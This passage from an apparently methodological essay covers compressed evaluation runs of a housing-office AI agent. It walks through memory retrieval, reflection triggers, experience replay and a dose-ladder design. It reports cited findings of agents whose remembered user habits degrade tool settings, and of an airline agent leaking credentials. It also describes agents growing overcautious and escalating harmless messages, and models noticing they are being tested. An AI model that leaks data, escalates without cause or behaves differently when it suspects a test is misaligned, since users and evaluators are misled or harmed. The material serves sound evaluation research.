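| Similar repair, 8 hours old | 0.96 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.66 |
| Crisis, 60 days old, as in deployment | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| Crisis, 2 days old, as in the compressed run | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.99 |

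The crisis note ranks below the repair note in deployment but above it in the compressed run. Once the agent retrieves the crisis note, it counts as recent again, so the agent is even more likely to retrieve it next time. Stretching the simulated clock so that six days of work cover 180 days doesn't solve this, because the repair note would then be 240 hours old and score 1.00, still below the old crisis note's 1.20. The compressed run has too few ordinary notes, so the remedy is to fill the agent's memory with dated notes from old logs. Researchers can check whether this has worked by recording which notes the agent retrieves for each task.

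Crowding matters only if a note about one subject can change work on another. The best evidence that it can comes from *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, which paired 105 professional tasks with memories of the user's private habits. In one example, a user who skims novels asks for a large merge of product catalogues, and the remembered habit may lead the agent to choose quick validation over a comprehensive check. Across eight models, agents with these memories changed 38% to 83% of the critical settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% for agents with neutral memories. The effect also appeared in three widely used memory frameworks, which often dropped the personal context and stored the habit as a general instruction.

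Some of this effect came from shared vocabulary, since a memory containing the word "quick" may point towards a setting with that name. The researchers therefore gave each task memories that were written for another task and shared no words with it. 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of degraded settings saturated, jumping from 0.07 to 0.88 when a quarter of the memories in the prompt were biased and reaching only 0.89 when all of them were. GPT-5.4's rate rose steadily from 0.07 to 0.31 as the share of biased memories grew. A compressed run that overfills the prompt with crisis notes would therefore overstate the drift of an agent like GPT-5.4. The drift of an agent like Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on how often the prompt contains any crisis notes and hardly at all on how many it contains.

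These rates describe a worst case. The researchers revised each scenario over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible, and they make no claim about how often it occurs in actual use. The memories described personality traits, not crises, and each test involved a single tool call. But some real tools have the same weakness as the invented ones. A scan of 6,062 real tools flagged 608 with vulnerable settings, and the researchers induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

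Telling the agent to ignore irrelevant memories is a weak remedy. It cut GPT-5.4's rate only from 0.50 to 0.33, and the tested agent would have different instructions from the deployed one.

Extra notes also make causes harder to find. In a case study in *DriftGuard*, an airline-booking agent retrieved five memories and leaked a user's credentials, and only one of the five stopped the leak when neutralised. Testing notes individually works when a single note is to blame. If three crisis notes are each enough to cause a failure, neutralising any one of them won't prevent it, and researchers could wrongly conclude that none of them was responsible. They should remove all three and then restore them one at a time.

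### Reflections that come early

The characters in *Generative Agents* also drew general conclusions from their memories. Two or three times a day, when the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, the program had the model write reflections, such as that a character was dedicated to his research, and stored them as new memories. An agent that reflects this way can turn one night's experience into a conclusion about its whole job.

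Suppose the housing agent scores only events it considers notable. Ordinary work earns 12 points a day, and a crisis of three messages earns 30. In deployment the agent reflects about 15 times, and a crisis supplies at most a fifth of the points that trigger any one reflection, unless two crises fall close together. A compressed run with crises at tasks 200, 600 and 1,000 reaches the 150 points needed for a reflection just after the third crisis, and 60% of those points come from crises. The same run without crises collects 72 points and never reflects, so comparing the two runs would count the whole effect of reflecting as an effect of the crises.

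Some current designs process memories without waiting for a threshold. In the tool-drift tests, the three memory frameworks extracted and summarised what to keep at the end of each conversation. With this kind of design, more crises produce proportionally more notes about crises, but they don't bring forward a reflection on everything else. Researchers need to know which kind of design they have, and they can find out by counting reflections in runs with and without events and reading what each one covers.

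It is better to start every run with a random number of points between 0 and 150 on the counter, as if it began partway through a deployment, and to inject one crisis into the event runs. Some no-event runs will then reflect too, so the comparison isolates what the crisis adds. Switching off the threshold would also remove an effect that occurs in deployment, where a crisis hastens reflection too.

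### Agents that expect another crisis

An agent that has seen three crises in a week may reasonably expect a fourth. Suppose half of all crisis messages contain the words "I can't go on like this", and so does one ordinary message in 1,000, usually a complaint about a boiler. If 1 message in 12,000 is a crisis, as in deployment, a message with those words has about a 4% chance of coming from a tenant in crisis. If 1 in 400 is, as in the compressed run, the chance is 56%. Waking the duty officer for every such message is therefore sensible in the compressed run, even though it would be overcautious in deployment.

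Such an agent has changed its beliefs but may have kept its priorities. Researchers can test this by telling the agent the true rate of crises. If its overcaution disappears, it had learned the wrong rate. If the overcaution persists, the agent may have come to value caution more, or it may have ignored the figure. The same applies to hostile invoices, which may lead an agent to suspect every contractor. It also helps to add harmless messages that resemble crises, in their real proportion to actual crises, because the agent then learns that most alarming messages are harmless, such as those about boilers.

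The agent may also conclude that nobody receives this many suicidal messages in six days. Blind comparisons of individual messages would miss this problem, because each message may be convincing on its own. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes between models that recognise a famous test from memory and models that deduce from the context that someone is testing them. It describes a shift from the first to the second as models grow, which suggests that larger models are more likely to notice an implausible week.

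*Value Leakage* (2026) rates signs of such suspicion on a scale from 1 to 7. Any explicit mention of a test, a simulation or an artificial scenario scores at least 4, while a 7 requires the suspicion to be central to the model's reasoning. The word "test" alone does not always count, which matters for an agent that arranges boiler tests. If the share of runs scoring 4 or more rises with the number of events, the number of events is itself raising suspicion. Since an agent may suspect a test without writing so, the remedy is to keep each run plausible by including only one or two events.

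### Agents whose weights change

Reinforcement-learning researchers, who train systems through rewards, have studied deliberate oversampling for a decade. Many of their systems store past experiences and learn from random draws. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, drew surprising experiences more often. They measured surprise by the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value that a system had predicted for a situation and a new estimate based on what happened next. If experience i has priority pᵢ, the probability of drawing it is

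P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α

The exponent α sets how strongly sampling favours surprising experiences, and at 0 every experience is equally likely to be drawn. Favouring surprising experiences helps when useful ones are rare, and it beat equal sampling on 41 of 49 Atari games.

But it also biases learning, because the system fits a world in which surprising things happen too often. To correct this, Schaul and colleagues scale each update by

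w = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

where N is the number of stored experiences. This is importance sampling inside the learning process, and β = 1 corrects fully for the raised frequency. Suppose the housing agent trains on 1,200 stored tasks, of which three are crises with 100 times the priority of the rest, and α is 1. Crises make up 0.25% of the store but 20% of the draws. At β = 1, each crisis update is a hundredth the size of an ordinary one, which cancels the extra draws. At β = 0.5, it is a tenth, so each crisis has ten times its fair influence.

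Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 or 0.5 and had it reach 1 only at the end of training, because they expected bias to matter most near the end. An agent that learns throughout its deployment has no final stage of training, so it would need full correction from the start. Even full correction restores only the proportions in the store, so if a compressed run has filled the store with 1 crisis in 400 tasks, researchers must divide the crisis weights by a further 30 to match real use.

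Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* that minimising squared errors on cases drawn in proportion to their error is equivalent to minimising cubed errors on cases drawn with equal probability. Oversampling therefore changes the system's goal. They also point out that priorities become outdated and that the draws cover the range of experience poorly.

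*Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) tested prioritised sampling on a task of learning the value of each of 50 states in a row, with a reward only at the end. Every prioritised method learned faster than equal sampling when the system stored a separate value for each state. With a neural network, the simplest version, which had no importance weights, made larger errors early on, probably because it drew the final step too often and the network overestimated the states nearby. In tasks where the system also chose its actions, no prioritised method consistently beat equal sampling. Similarly, a housing agent that overlearns from crises might treat an angry tenant as a suicidal one.

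Researchers have since applied the technique to language models. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same sampling rule and a correction that rises to 1 during training. All this research is about how well systems learn to earn rewards, so it bears only indirectly on values.

Medical prediction offers evidence about how rebalancing training data affects judgements of risk. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, trained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They rebalanced the training data so that half the cases had the outcome being predicted, although in one dataset it originally occurred in under 2%. Rebalancing made the models' probabilities less accurate, raising the mean squared error by 0.029 to 0.080, and did not improve their ranking of patients by risk. Andersen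 and colleagues also review earlier simulations in which models trained this way overestimated the probability of the rare outcome.

The size of the damage depends on the rebalancing method. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) measured the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across five datasets. The gap was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.064 after duplicating rare cases and 0.186 after discarding common ones. A compressed run that keeps three crises and drops 29 of every 30 ordinary tasks resembles the last method. In the worst-affected dataset, which had 70 common cases for each rare one, discarding common cases raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395, mainly because only about 50 training cases remained.

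If oversampling changes only how often crises appear, arithmetic can correct the model's predictions. Suppose a model learned from equal numbers of crises and ordinary messages, and it gives a message a 90% chance of being a crisis, or odds of 9 to 1. At the real rate of one crisis per 11,999 ordinary messages, the odds fall to 9 to 11,999, so the true chance is about 0.075%. Liu found that this correction did not work for invented rare cases, because they change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. The correction may also fail for crises written by a language model, for the same reason.

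In Liu's tests, adjusting the predictions against separate, real data reduced the gap from 0.061 to 0.021 for models trained with invented cases. In some of the simulations that Andersen and colleagues review, this kind of recalibration was incomplete. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to let it keep learning on ordinary tasks at real event rates, then test whether its judgements recover.

### What run weights can repair

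Run weights are applied after a run ends, so they can change how much the run counts but not what the agent learned during it. They are useful when a study contains too many runs with many events. When real crises are rare, a run with ten of them gets a weight near zero, so any suspicion those crises cause in the agent barely affects the estimate.

The weights fail when the researchers have kept the real number of events. In the half-life example, the deployment and the compressed run both average three crises, so every weight is 1 and weighting leaves the false result unchanged. Including the timing of events in the weights would not help. In a real deployment with three crises, the chance that all three fall within 1,200 tasks is about 1 in 300. The other 299 cases matter most, and no weight can recover them because a 1,200-task run can never contain them.

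Nor can weights undo crowded retrieval, early reflection or wrong expectations, all of which happen inside a run.

### A precedent from aircraft testing

Extra events don't always make an agent look worse. In aircraft structures, an unusually high load can slow crack growth under the ordinary loads that follow, an effect called retardation. AFGROW's *Retardation Under Spectrum Loading*, part of an online handbook on aircraft design, describes experiments in which reducing the highest loads made cracks grow faster. A test with too many rare loads can therefore make a structure seem more durable than it is.

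Engineers handle this by "clipping", which lowers the rarest loads to a cap but keeps them in the sequence. AFGROW's *Clipping* recommends capping loads that occur less than about 10 times in 1,000 flights, because some aircraft may never meet them. Zhu, Zhu and Cao (2026), in *High-Load Clipping Method for Aircraft Structural Fatigue Load Spectra and Experimental Verification*, also warn that extremely rare high loads can produce potentially dangerous test results. The order of the loads matters too, since sorting the same loads into blocks, from low to high or high to low, gave longer lives than applying them at random, especially when the blocks were large.

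An agent might behave similarly. If a housing officer corrects it after a crisis, it may check identities more carefully for weeks, and a run full of crises would make it look safer than an agent that never met one. At an average of three crises per deployment, about 5% of deployments have none, and about 97% never receive the hostile invoice. Researchers should therefore report no-event runs separately instead of using them only as a baseline. These runs resemble clipping, since an ordinary request replaces the crisis. The analogy ends there, because engineers have measured how high loads affect metal, but nobody has made the equivalent measurements for agents.

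### The dose ladder

The main check on all these distortions is a dose ladder, which compares runs with 0, 1, 3 and 10 triggering events. Half the runs with several events should have them close together and half should have them far apart. In a run of 1,200 tasks, the last event could always fall at task 900, with a probe at the end. Three events would then fall at tasks 800, 850 and 900, or at 100, 500 and 900. Runs with the same number of neutral messages instead of events would show whether the number of interruptions matters regardless of content.

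If each event independently has a chance c of changing the agent, the share of agents changed after k events is 1 − (1 − c)^k, regardless of how the events are spaced. With c = 5%, that is 5% after one event, 14% after three and 40% after ten. Departures from this pattern suggest different mechanisms. The figures below are invented.

| Pattern | 1 event | 3 spread out | 3 close together | 10 close together |
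|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent effects | 5% | 14% | 14% | 40% |
| Saturation | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Build-up with quick recovery | 2% | 6% | 35% | 90% |
| Build-up with slow recovery | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal | 5% | 12% | 12% | 3% |

The slow-recovery row shows the half-life example. Spacing makes no difference there because even the widest gap is far shorter than 4,000 tasks, so the only warning sign is the jump between one event and three. A reversal suggests that the agent has begun to suspect a test or has become more careful, and its suspicion scores may show which.

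How to extrapolate to the real rate depends on the pattern. If the effects are independent, researchers can estimate c more precisely by using all the groups at once. With 80 runs at each dose and c = 5%, the relative standard error is 49% from the one-event group alone and 14% from the three groups with events combined, provided that no agent changes without an event. Under independence, the predicted share of changed deployments is 1 − e^(−3c), or 14% with c = 5%.

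If the effect saturates, only the one-event result matters. With a 20% effect, the prediction is 20% of the 95% of deployments that have at least one crisis, or 19%. The formula for independent effects would give 45%. For the hostile invoice, multiplying the one-event result by the base rate works under any pattern.

If the agent recovers quickly, the one-event group is again the best guide, because real crises are usually much further apart than any in the laboratory. If it recovers slowly, the compressed runs can't predict the result for three crises, and researchers need the longer runs that measure the half-life.

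Researchers should drop the high-dose estimate if the trend across the dose ladder reverses or if neutral messages cause the same change as crises. If suspicion increases with the dose, they should keep only the doses at which it is no more common than in the no-event runs. If ten crises change most agents and one changes none, the finding applies only to crises that occur close together. If none of 80 one-event runs shows a change, then by the rule of three the chance of a change could still be as high as 3.75% per crisis, or about 11% per deployment if the effects are independent. Researchers should report that upper limit, not a rate extrapolated from ten events.

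The ladder may miss smaller distortions. With 40 runs at each spacing, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to about 41%, but they would usually miss a rise to 25%. A full ladder also takes 320 runs, slightly more than the number suggested earlier for estimating effects and searching for new events combined, so it makes sense only for the event that contributes most to the total, which for the housing agent is the crisis.

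A version that uses memory snapshots could cover every dose from one to ten events in one run. Al-Tawaha and colleagues probed frozen copies of an agent's memory as its history grew, and researchers could do the same after each event in a ten-event run. Each snapshot would show the agent soon after its latest event, so the snapshots could reveal a threshold or a reversal but not whether the change lasts.
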